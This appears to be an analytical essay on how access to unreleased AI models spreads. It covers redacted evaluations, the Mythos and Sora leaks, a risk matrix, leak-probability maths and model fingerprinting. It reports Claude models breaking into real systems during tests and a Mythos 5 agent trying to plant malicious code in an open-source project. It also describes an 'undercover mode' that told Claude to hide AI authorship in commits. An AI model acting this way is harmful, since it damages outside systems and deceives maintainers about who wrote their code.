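METR's first big report after the dispute came out on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

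Anthropic used its right to redact to cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had cut.

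Some of the material cleared for publication was awkward for Anthropic. In the public version of a report in August, the company said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two times and commented that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

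METR also disagreed openly with Anthropic about a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR might have struggled to publish that if its conclusions had needed Anthropic's approval, so the promise of independence seems to have held, at least for conclusions.

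Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. With a range that wide, it matters a great deal which evidence an evaluator saw and how it weighed it. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

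Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had objected to this kind of arrangement in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra pointed out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider can verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can keep a client's books private because other accountants know what a clean audit involves. AI evaluators don't have such standards yet, and Cotra argues that they can't develop them from opaque judgments.

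Anthropic's case for the redactions is also strong. If a company has found ways for AI to speed up AI research, publishing the evidence would give its rivals those methods. That would hurt Anthropic's business and speed up the progress that worries METR. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. Judged only on whether they stopped capabilities from spreading, the redactions probably worked.

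That argument is weaker when the reader would keep the evidence secret. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off" that the company continues to assess.

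Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that the commercial reasons for keeping the material from the public did not rule out showing it in confidence to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. This seems fair, because Anthropic's stated worry was about other AI developers. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but Anthropic had already accepted that risk with METR and would need to explain why members of Parliament pose a greater one.

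### What a signature can't prevent

A confidentiality agreement works best against publication under the tester's own name. If a Glasswing member published a bulletin that its contract forbade, Anthropic would know who had broken the contract. A useful trick that an engineer mentions to a former colleague is much harder to trace. The colleague has signed no agreement and may not know that the trick came from an unreleased model.

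Agreements also can't make people forget what they have learned. An evaluator who knows that a certain training method fails will avoid it in the next job, perhaps without consciously breaking a promise. The measures Reuters described are meant to address this by controlling what evaluators see and where they work next. Cooling-off periods, which Charnock and colleagues suggest, would at least let the knowledge go out of date.

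These measures have drawbacks for safety. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies at once would also make it harder to compare them, which is one of the most useful things an outsider can do. OpenAI named METR as a partner in November, a month after Anthropic had taken in METR's team. If either company has adopted such a ban, it presumably applies to individual evaluators and not to whole organisations. METR could then keep its two teams separate, but they couldn't share what they had learned with each other.

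Strict secrecy can also hide a danger that the public ought to know about. METR's right to disclose important redactions only partly solves this. Readers learn that evidence is missing, but the evidence doesn't reach anyone who could act on it, and Byrne's committee has had to ask Anthropic for the unredacted report. A whistleblowing exception would do more, by letting a tester take a serious concern to a regulator or a parliament without the developer's consent. METR's and OpenAI's accounts of their arrangements cover what evaluators may publish, which is little help to a tester who can't publish the most alarming evidence without revealing the developer's most valuable secret.

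## How does access pass beyond the people who were admitted?

A tester's confidentiality agreement doesn't bind a friend who uses the tester's login, and the developer may not know that the friend has access. Anthropic had this problem from the day it announced Mythos Preview.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) was the first to report, on 21 April, that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on 7 April, the day it was announced, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documentation and an anonymous source. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. There is therefore little doubt that the group had access, but most of the other details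 rest on one person's word.

The group met in a channel on Discord, a chat service, where members hunt for information about unreleased models. One member had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor and had permission to use the company's models and software for that work. The group combined this permission with public information and details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers, according to Bloomberg's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The member's permission apparently also worked for a model that Anthropic had meant for other people, and nobody seems to have broken into Anthropic's own systems.

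The contractor evaluated models, while Project Glasswing's members hunt for bugs. Some suppliers also have access to the developer's models, so counting only Glasswing members understates how many organisations might be able to reach a restricted model.

Bloomberg's source said that the group wanted to play with new models and had not tried any cybersecurity prompts. According to the source, the group instead chose tasks such as building simple websites to avoid detection. Bloomberg's wording suggests that the source is the contractor, who would have good reason to play down what happened.

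More worryingly, the source claimed that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". If that is true, the fault was probably in how the supplier's permissions worked in general, rather than in a mistake made during a hurried launch.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The phrase "investigating a report" suggests that Anthropic learned of the group from journalists, two weeks after the access began. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published.

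Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation. It is still unclear how many people used the model, when they lost access, and whether they really had other models too. Anthropic's statement offered some reassurance about an intrusion into its own systems, but people who use a model inside a supplier's environment can still learn what it does and keep its outputs.

Security specialists were not surprised. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) described the group's techniques as ordinary and well known. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the companies Anthropic had admitted, and that each addition made a leak more likely. The incident doesn't support his further conclusion that if a random Discord group could get in,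 China already had. The group had a member with genuine permission, which most outsiders lack. The risk is real because a government could recruit or bribe such a person, but the incident isn't evidence that one did.

### The artists who opened up Sora

Admitted testers can also share access on purpose. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, posted a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with the unreleased model. The tool passed the public's requests to OpenAI's servers, apparently using credentials from the early-access program.

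The artists explained themselves in an open letter. OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but they had come to believe they were there for "art washing", meaning that their involvement made the product look good to other artists. They were not against using AI to make art, but they complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it.

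OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists about three hours after the tool appeared. It said taking part was voluntary and nobody had to give feedback or even use Sora. According to OpenAI, the artists only had to use the model responsibly and not share confidential details. OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December, less than two weeks after the suspension.

The artists objected to, among other things, a form of publication review, which is meant to prevent leaks. Strict terms can therefore give testers a reason to leak, especially if they are unpaid and feel the developer is using them. A security firm that depends on early access to a model has much more to lose by leaking than they do.

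The artists wanted publicity, so OpenAI found out almost immediately. The Discord group wanted to go unnoticed and kept its access for at least two weeks. Leaks that become public quickly are probably less dangerous, because the developer can respond. Public cases are also a poor guide to how often access spreads, since a careful group that never contacts a journalist may never appear in the news.

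### Why the developer loses track of users

A developer knows most about the organisations it admits directly. Each partner then chooses which of its staff may log in, even under Google's Fairwind rule. The developer may not know who those people are unless the contract requires the partner to name them.

Many partners also use contractors. Contractors often sign agreements with the partner or an agency, so the developer may have no direct promise from the person using its model. Contractors move between clients, and their logins may keep working after they leave. They may also work for several AI companies at once, which gives them a good idea of how each sets up its systems.

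Shared accounts make users even harder to identify. A team might share one API key, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it is allowed to use a service. If an engineer builds the key into an internal tool, everyone who opens the tool can use the restricted model. The model developer's logs show only one customer, so heavy use by many people can look the same as heavy use by the original team.

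A colleague from another department may borrow a tool without knowing that it runs on a restricted model. To find out who sent a request, the developer has to ask the partner, which may have to ask a contractor's employer, which may have to ask the contractor. Each of them could lose business by answering honestly.

Developers can misjudge what happens at a supplier even when everyone there has permission. In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), but the environment was online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

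Anthropic discovered this by reviewing old records. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it began the review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six were affected. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' behaviour.

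No unauthorised person used a model in these tests. But if Anthropic could be wrong about whether a supplier's test environment was connected to the internet, it could also miss a few extra people using another supplier's login.

### The RUSI study of outside access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. Google supported the project.

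The study covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models. It leaves out government evaluators, customers and security partners. It therefore applies to the contractor in the Mythos incident but not to most of Glasswing's members.

Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks:

- theft of the model, including by distillation
- reconstruction, when someone learns enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one
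- manipulation of the model itself
- jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that continues after the agreed period

Their matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means it helps significantly, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. These are the ratings for four of the kinds of access and three of the risks.

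| Kind of access | Model theft | Compromised credentials | Access that continues too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | High |
| Using the computing infrastructure | Medium | High | High |

The study rates the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access and sending prompts as among the least risky, although the matrix mentions credentials that evaluators share "inadequately". This ranking could mislead someone running a large tester program because it doesn't consider how many people have each kind of access. If a developer lets five outsiders examine a model's internals and thousands send it prompts, most leaks could well come from the lower-rated access.

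The study calls its ratings indicative, and the evidence behind them is thin. Many of its examples come from outside third-party testing. As an example of access that continues too long, it describes a contractor that left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone, which is a different kind of mistake. The matrix also marks the combination of compromised credentials and access to a model's tools and login tokens "not applicable", although another table in the study links the two.

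In one example that does involve outside testers, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, with no adversary involved. But somebody must have uploaded the files, so it seems closer to the Sora leak than to an accident. Meta was in a worse position than OpenAI because it couldn't switch off copies on other people's computers.

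The study's recommendations come in three groups:

1. Developers, evaluators and policymakers should agree on common terms for levels of access. The study suggests a three-step scale, from sending prompts to full access to a model's weights and training data.
2. They should develop shared standards for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access. Evaluators would ask only for what a test requires, and both sides would agree in advance how to handle a breach.
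3. They should collect data on real incidents, share it, and use it to revise the matrix. Governments should keep their rules compatible so that evaluators can work across borders.

The study also lists controls such as hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, searches for dormant accounts, and a security assessment of evaluators before they get access.

In the Mythos case, the most useful control would probably have been least privilege, which means giving each person only the permissions their task requires. The contractor's permissions should not have covered Mythos Preview unless the job involved that model. A hardware key or an expiry date would have been less effective, since the contractor had a current login and was apparently willing to help the others.

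### How quickly does the risk grow?

Lindner's point that each new user makes a leak more likely can be illustrated with a simple calculation. Suppose that each of *n* users has the same probability *p* of passing on access in a given month, and that the users act independently. One user doesn't pass it on with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one leak is therefore:

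1 − (1 − p)^n

There seems to be no public data from which to estimate *p*, so the values in this table are assumptions.

| Users | One month, *p* = 0.01% | One year, *p* = 0.01% a month | One month, *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% | 5% |
| 200 | 2% | 21% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 70% | 63% |
| 4,000 | 33% | 99% | 98% |

If *p*, the chance that a given user causes a leak in a month, is 0.1%, a program with 1,000 users has a 63% chance of at least one leak in a month, and one with 4,000 users has a 98% chance. Even if *p* is only 0.01%, a program with 1,000 users has a 70% chance of at least one leak over a year. A long program can therefore be risky even if almost everyone in it is trustworthy.

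Some users are less careful than others. If ten people each have a 10% chance of passing on access in a month, the chance of at least one leak that month is 65%, slightly higher than for the 1,000 careful users. Someone who spends their free time hunting for unreleased models is presumably a much bigger risk than a typical security engineer at a bank. A developer might reduce the risk more by keeping out a few such people than by halving the size of its program.

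The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because users at the same company rely on the same systems. For the same risk per account, this correlation makes leaks rarer but larger. For example, suppose 1,000 users are split evenly among 20 companies, each with a 0.1% chance per month of a failure that exposes all 50 of its accounts. If there are no other leaks, each account still has a 0.1% chance of being exposed, but the chance of any leak that month is about 2%, compared with 63% with independent leaks.

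A failure at one supplier can also affect several developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular traced breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue. Irregular told all four companies in late July, but they disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last. One leak can also make another more likely. Mercor's data breach helped the Discord group find Mythos.

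Monitoring mainly affects how long a leak lasts. With 4,000 users and a *p* of 0.1%, there would be four leaks a month on average. If each lasted two weeks, about two would be open at any time. If the developer closed each one within three hours, as OpenAI did with Sora, a leak would be open less than 2% of the time. Fast detection could therefore reduce total exposure more than a hundredfold, even if it prevented no leaks.

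Hidden leaks would be hard to detect that fast. Classifiers that look for cyberattacks are unlikely to flag someone building a simple website. To catch the Discord group, Anthropic would have needed to notice that the wrong person was using an account, or that an evaluation contractor was using a model unrelated to their work. An unfamiliar device or location might reveal that someone had borrowed an account, but contractors who work from home and teams that share keys would set off many false alarms.

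Privacy also limits what a developer can investigate afterwards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) described a system that Anthropic introduced for business customers in September, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. This will appeal to customers with confidential data, but a developer that keeps no transcripts can't do the kind of search that Anthropic did in July. If the 30-day retention rule for Mythos models already applied in April, Anthropic should still have had records of everything the group had done with Mythos when Bloomberg published its story, though it would have needed to identify the right account to find them.

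## What traces do unreleased models leave in public, and how reliable are they?

Anthropic apparently learned about the Discord group from journalists, so outsiders sometimes notice use that a model's developer has missed. They usually have little evidence. A company might credit the model in a security bulletin, an engineer might leave its code name in a published program, or an unfamiliar model might appear on a public website, where people try to guess its developer from its writing style. A credit is good evidence that someone outside the developer used an unreleased model. A code name shows only that the model exists, and guesses from style are wrong far more often than published accuracy figures suggest.

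### Users who name the model

In April 2026 Mozilla announced that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 security bugs found by Mythos Preview. This trace is unusually direct, because Mozilla had used the model itself and said so. But the official list of security fixes would have misled anyone who relied on it.

That list credited Claude with only three CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the 271 bugs were probably minor. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* contradicted this, rating 180 of the bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

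The confusion came from how Mozilla gives credit. Bugs that its own staff find go into a few large "rollup" entries without individual credit. The 271 bugs went into these entries because Mozilla's staff had run Mythos Preview. The three credited bugs had come from separate work by Anthropic's red team a couple of months earlier. The rollup entries held 316 bugs in total, so adding them up would not have given the right number either. The total was higher because Mozilla's staff also find bugs by hand, with other models, and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd input until it breaks.

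Even a correct count would not show how much the model contributed. Mozilla had already built a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and had found serious bugs by running Claude Opus 4.6 in it. Mozilla attributes the jump in results to both better models and better techniques for using them.

These traces also appear late. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, and it published a dozen early only because Mythos had attracted so much interest. A bank that fixes its private software may never publish anything.

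Another declared trace came from mathematics. On 6 November 2026 Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system was "running a non-public Anthropic model" on PSI's own infrastructure and had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

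Lean's check settles whether the theorem is true, but not which model found the proof. Outsiders have only PSI's word for that, and PSI did not name the model. "Non-public" could mean one of the Mythos models, which hundreds of organisations can use, or a model Anthropic has shown to almost nobody. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, called the model "an internal Claude model", which sounds more like the second. But Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was repeating PSI's account and did not know how much of the work the start-up's harness had done.

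The proof also suggests there was access that outsiders had not known about. Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program are for security work, which does not include proving theorems about quantum computers, so PSI probably got the model through some other arrangement.

PSI had told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before the announcement, on condition of secrecy. Four researchers at Stanford had also read the proof and sent comments, though PSI's announcement doesn't make clear when they saw it. So at least one person outside both companies knew what the model could do before the public trace appeared.

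Evaluators also leave traces by disclosing their tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) lists a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 among the models examined by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. It was published on 1 April, when the model's successor, Opus 4.6, was already public. System cards also name some testers, and Anthropic's included METR's summary on Mythos 5.1. These traces are reliable because the developer and the tester agree on what happened, but they are incomplete because the developer can leave people out. OpenAI, for example, never named the 20 or so customers who got GPT-5.6 Sol first.

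### Names left in code

AI developers sometimes reveal unreleased models by accident. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included a debugging file in an update to Claude Code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the tool's full source code, nearly 2,000 files. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found the archive and posted it online. Developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic took it down, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak exposed no customer data.

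The leaked source code of Anthropic's AI coding tool contained the names of two unreleased models, Capybara and Numbat. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about a powerful new model called both Mythos and Capybara. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Roy Paz, a security researcher who took the source code as further evidence that a launch was near. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a week later.

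The code name Capybara was good evidence that a new model existed, but weaker evidence of what the model was or what Anthropic would do with it. *Inside Claude Code* took Capybara for a variant of Claude 4.6, whereas the draft post described a new tier above Anthropic's largest models. Paz thought Anthropic would probably release a fast and a slow version, but the company announced a single preview with no plan for general release. Numbat is even harder to interpret, because a name in a file doesn't show whether the model was finished or whether anyone outside Anthropic used it.

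The leak also let rivals learn about one of the model's weaknesses without any tester breaking a promise. In Anthropic's internal figures, the eighth version of Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version.

### What undercover mode removed

The leaked code also included a setting called "undercover mode", which affects how much anyone can trust credits in public code. Programmers record each change to a shared project as a commit, with a short message describing it. Claude Code normally adds a line naming the Claude model as a co-author. If everyone left that line in, researchers could search public projects for the names of unreleased models.

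Claude Code's undercover mode switched on automatically when an Anthropic employee worked on a public project, according to WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode*. It added instructions to Claude's prompt to keep code names, unreleased version numbers, chat channels, project names and other internal information out of commit messages. The instructions, which included "Do not blow your cover," also banned co-author lines and any mention that the writer was an AI.

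Many people saw this as an ordinary precaution. AkitaOnRails' *claude code source code leaked what we found inside* (2026) and the security firm Trend Micro described the setting as a way to stop Claude from accidentally revealing internal information. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, called the affair a "nothingburger", noting that any user can already turn off the co-author line and that only Anthropic's staff have secret model names to protect.

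Critics thought Anthropic was passing off a machine's work as a person's. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* recounts that they pointed to an instruction to write commit messages "as a human developer would". Another commenter on Hacker News noted that the examples of banned text included a credit to Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, so the setting did more than hide secret names.

The critics are right that the ban on crediting Claude hides AI use from the people who run these projects, some of whom want to know when an AI wrote the code they are reviewing. But banning every credit could also have protected secrets. If employees credited Claude whenever they used a public model, a missing credit would suggest that they had used an unreleased one. METR warns its staff against honest denials for much the same reason, since declining to deny something would then suggest that it was true.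 The instructions don't show whether Anthropic cared more about hiding AI use or protecting secrets.

In either case, the setting concerned Anthropic's own staff, not outside testers. *Inside Claude Code* speculated that it might help Anthropic work with unannounced partners. The setting still shows that a missing credit is poor evidence that nobody used a model.

Some tools leave better records. Every commit from GitHub's Copilot coding agent lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. The commit also links to a log of the agent's session, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains. This record shows that an AI did the work, but the author line gives the product's name, not the model's.

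Model names can also leak through the catalogues of companies that sell access to models. Glasswing members can reach Mythos Preview through three cloud companies, each of which needs a name for it in its systems. Counting these names would be a bad way to count models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that OpenRouter often lists one model several times, for instance as a dated version, a name that always points to the latest version, and a free tier. Of 342 listings in July 2026, 165 remained after Bruckner removed duplicates and models that didn't suit the study. Names can also mislead, since one company's flagship model behaved so much like a freely downloadable Qwen model from Alibaba that Bruckner's test could not tell them apart.

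Testing can also leave unintended traces. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 an agent running Mythos 5 in an AISI evaluation tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and the institute later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

### Unnamed models on public websites

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known place where developers test unreleased models under false names. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to rank the models.

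Arena has had rules for unreleased models since March 2024, when LMSYS ran the site. The original policy (LMSYS, 2024) counted a model as unreleased if nobody could download its weights or use it through a public service. The site gave the model an anonymous label, collected votes until its score settled, and reported the result privately to the developer. The current version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps this procedure and requires at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws the model first. Arena also shares users' conversations with the developer.

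LMArena has told users that models with code names are pre-release models, often available on its site before anywhere else. According to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 there as "summit", and Google DeepMind tested an image generator as "Nano Banana".

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) give the best count of these tests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They collected random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. To find out who had made a model, they asked it, "Who are you?" This linked 64 private models to ten developers, but the researchers could not identify the makers of another 14, about one in six, even though they could talk to the models directly.

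*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly criticised developers for testing many variants and publishing only the best score. Most of its authors worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the same leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had long had rules for such tests and would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, as its current rules do. LMArena therefore disputed the criticism more than the existence of private testing.

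Counts of variants don't measure how far capabilities have spread, because a variant can be a slightly different version of the same model, or even an exact copy. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. An outsider who saw both under different labels would probably have counted two models.

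The model tested on Arena may also differ from the one the developer later releases. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was customised to please human voters, and Arena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was so (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a developer wants a public score before release, Arena now asks for written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical. For anonymous tests, it marks the score as preliminary until people have voted on the released version.

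How far a model's capabilities spread through such a site depends on how users reach the model. On Arena, users can't choose which two models answer them, and at least one of the two must be publicly available. Someone who wanted thousands of answers from "summit" would have had to run a great many battles. On OpenRouter, where Horizon Alpha appeared, a customer picks a model by name and can query it repeatedly. An anonymous model is therefore much more useful there to someone who wants to learn its habits or train another model on its outputs.

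### Recognising a model from its behaviour

When a model has no name, or a false one, people can try to identify it by fingerprinting. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) distinguishes between active methods, which send questions to the model, and methods that use only its existing outputs. Active methods are usually easier because the investigator chooses the questions. With a published bug report or patch, the investigator can use only the text that is there.

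*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that asking "Who are you?" identified every model tested more than 90% of the time. But models mostly gave only a family name, such as Llama, and not the version. This makes an unreleased model hard to identify, because it often has the same family name as a public one. A developer can also instruct a model to give a different answer.

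Other methods rely on patterns in a model's answers that are harder to hide. Bruckner asked models in four languages for trivial things such as a random number between 1 and 100, a random colour or a coin flip. Models are bad at being random. On a typical question, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time, and the set of these answers serves as its fingerprint. To compare two models, Bruckner measured how far their answers differed on each question, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, and took the average. Testing all 165 models cost about $34.

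*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) addresses the harder problem of identifying the model behind a service when a company has given that model instructions that change how it answers. The method sends the service questions about the service's own subject. It then sends a set of known models the same questions, prompts to continue the service's answers, and follow-up questions. The known model whose responses are most similar is the match.

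In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a separate detector for each target model on Arena. They trained a small model to imitate the target, then blended it with its original version to produce answers that were close to the target's but didn't fully match them. The detector learned to rank the target's real answers above these imitations. Counting words was a less accurate way to identify models, especially closely related ones.

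Here are the main results for text:

| Method | What it had to decide | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier described in *Say Shibboleth* | Which of five companies' models wrote a text | 97% | 20% |
| Cho and Kim | Which of two answers to an Arena prompt came from the target | 91–100% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Which of 27 models runs a service | 81% | 4% |
| Bruckner | Which family a model belongs to | 60% | 18% |

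These high figures partly reflect how easy the tasks were. Five companies' models are much easier to tell apart than 27 individual models. Cho and Kim tested their detector on pairs of answers in which one always came from its target, a guarantee that a real investigator wouldn't have. Images may be easier to trace to a model than text. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) identified image generators with close to 99% accuracy, but it used prompts that the researchers had picked because they separated the models well.

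Results can also fall sharply on new data. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a method for detecting whether two services run related models by comparing how many tokens each counts in the same prompt. The method was perfect on the examples used to develop it, but on new ones it could assess only half the cases, and among those it recognised only half the related pairs. *SetPrint* (2026), which proposes another method, calls identifying a model's origin from text alone "challenging".

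The bigger difficulty with unreleased models is that most of these methods need a known model to compare against. Bruckner's test for checking a model's identity requires answers from a trusted copy. Li and colleagues' method can identify a model only if it is among the candidates, though it can also conclude that none of them fits. An outsider has no trusted copy of an unreleased model, so a fingerprint can show at most that a text matches no known model or resembles a certain family. A text that matches no known model might come from a secret new model, an old one with unusual instructions, or a model that someone trained on another's outputs.

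Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, because the test needs an immediate reply. Many leading models now work that way, so the cheapest method can't be used on some of the models people most want to identify.

Unnamed models are easier to identify after release. Anyone who saved answers from one can compare them with the public version's and find out, a few months later, which model they had been using. Even then, the developer may have changed the model before releasing it, as Meta did.

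### Why most matches would be wrong

Suppose a security company wants to know how many published bug reports an unreleased model wrote, and somehow has a detector for it. The detector flags 97% of the model's reports and wrongly flags 3% of the others. This assumption is generous, since the 97% in the table is for choosing among five companies, with no text from any other source. Suppose also that the model wrote one report in 1,000.

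The model wrote 100 of the 100,000 reports in a collection, and the detector flags 97 of those 100. It also flags 3% of the other 99,900, which is 2,997 reports. The model therefore wrote only 97 of the 3,094 flagged reports, so an investigator who picked one at random and accused its author of using the model would be wrong about 97% of the time.

The general formula, where *s* is the share of real cases that the detector flags, *f* the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, and *p* the share of all texts that come from the model, is:

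share of flags that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With the same detector, the answer depends almost entirely on how common the model's texts are.

| Texts that come from the model | Flagged texts that really do |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

If one text in 1,000 comes from an unreleased model, a detector needs a false-positive rate below about 0.1% for at least half of the texts it flags to be real. Bruckner's identity check, at its best-balanced setting, has false-positive and false-negative rates of 7.3% each, even though it can question the model.

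A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If two independent tests with these error rates are both positive, the chance that a flag is real rises from 3% to 51%. But independence is hard to achieve, because a person whose style resembles the model's will probably fool both tests.

The company can't trust any single flag, and it can't reliably estimate the total number of real cases either. It would expect 3,000 flags if the model had written none of the reports, and it got 3,094, so the extra 94 suggest the model wrote roughly 100. But this estimate assumes a false-positive rate of exactly 3%. At 3.1%, the detector would produce 3,100 flags even if the model had written none. Nobody knows such a detector's error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, least of all on new kinds of text.

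Fingerprinting is much more useful when there is already a good reason for suspicion. Arena's users know that a model with a code name is probably unreleased, and perhaps a dozen developers could plausibly have made it, so a detector that is right 80% or 90% of the time helps a lot. It would also help a developer that suspects a particular account, but it is nearly useless for searching the whole internet.

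### How much diffusion can outsiders infer?

Public traces can show outsiders that an organisation had access to an unreleased model. Mozilla used Mythos Preview on Firefox by April 2026, and if PSI's account is right, a start-up was using a non-public Anthropic model for mathematics by the autumn. Each credible trace raises the minimum number of organisations known to have had access by at least one, and its date is the latest that access could have begun. Such traces add little for Glasswing, because Anthropic has already said that it has about 200 members. The PSI case adds more because it suggests access outside the known programs.

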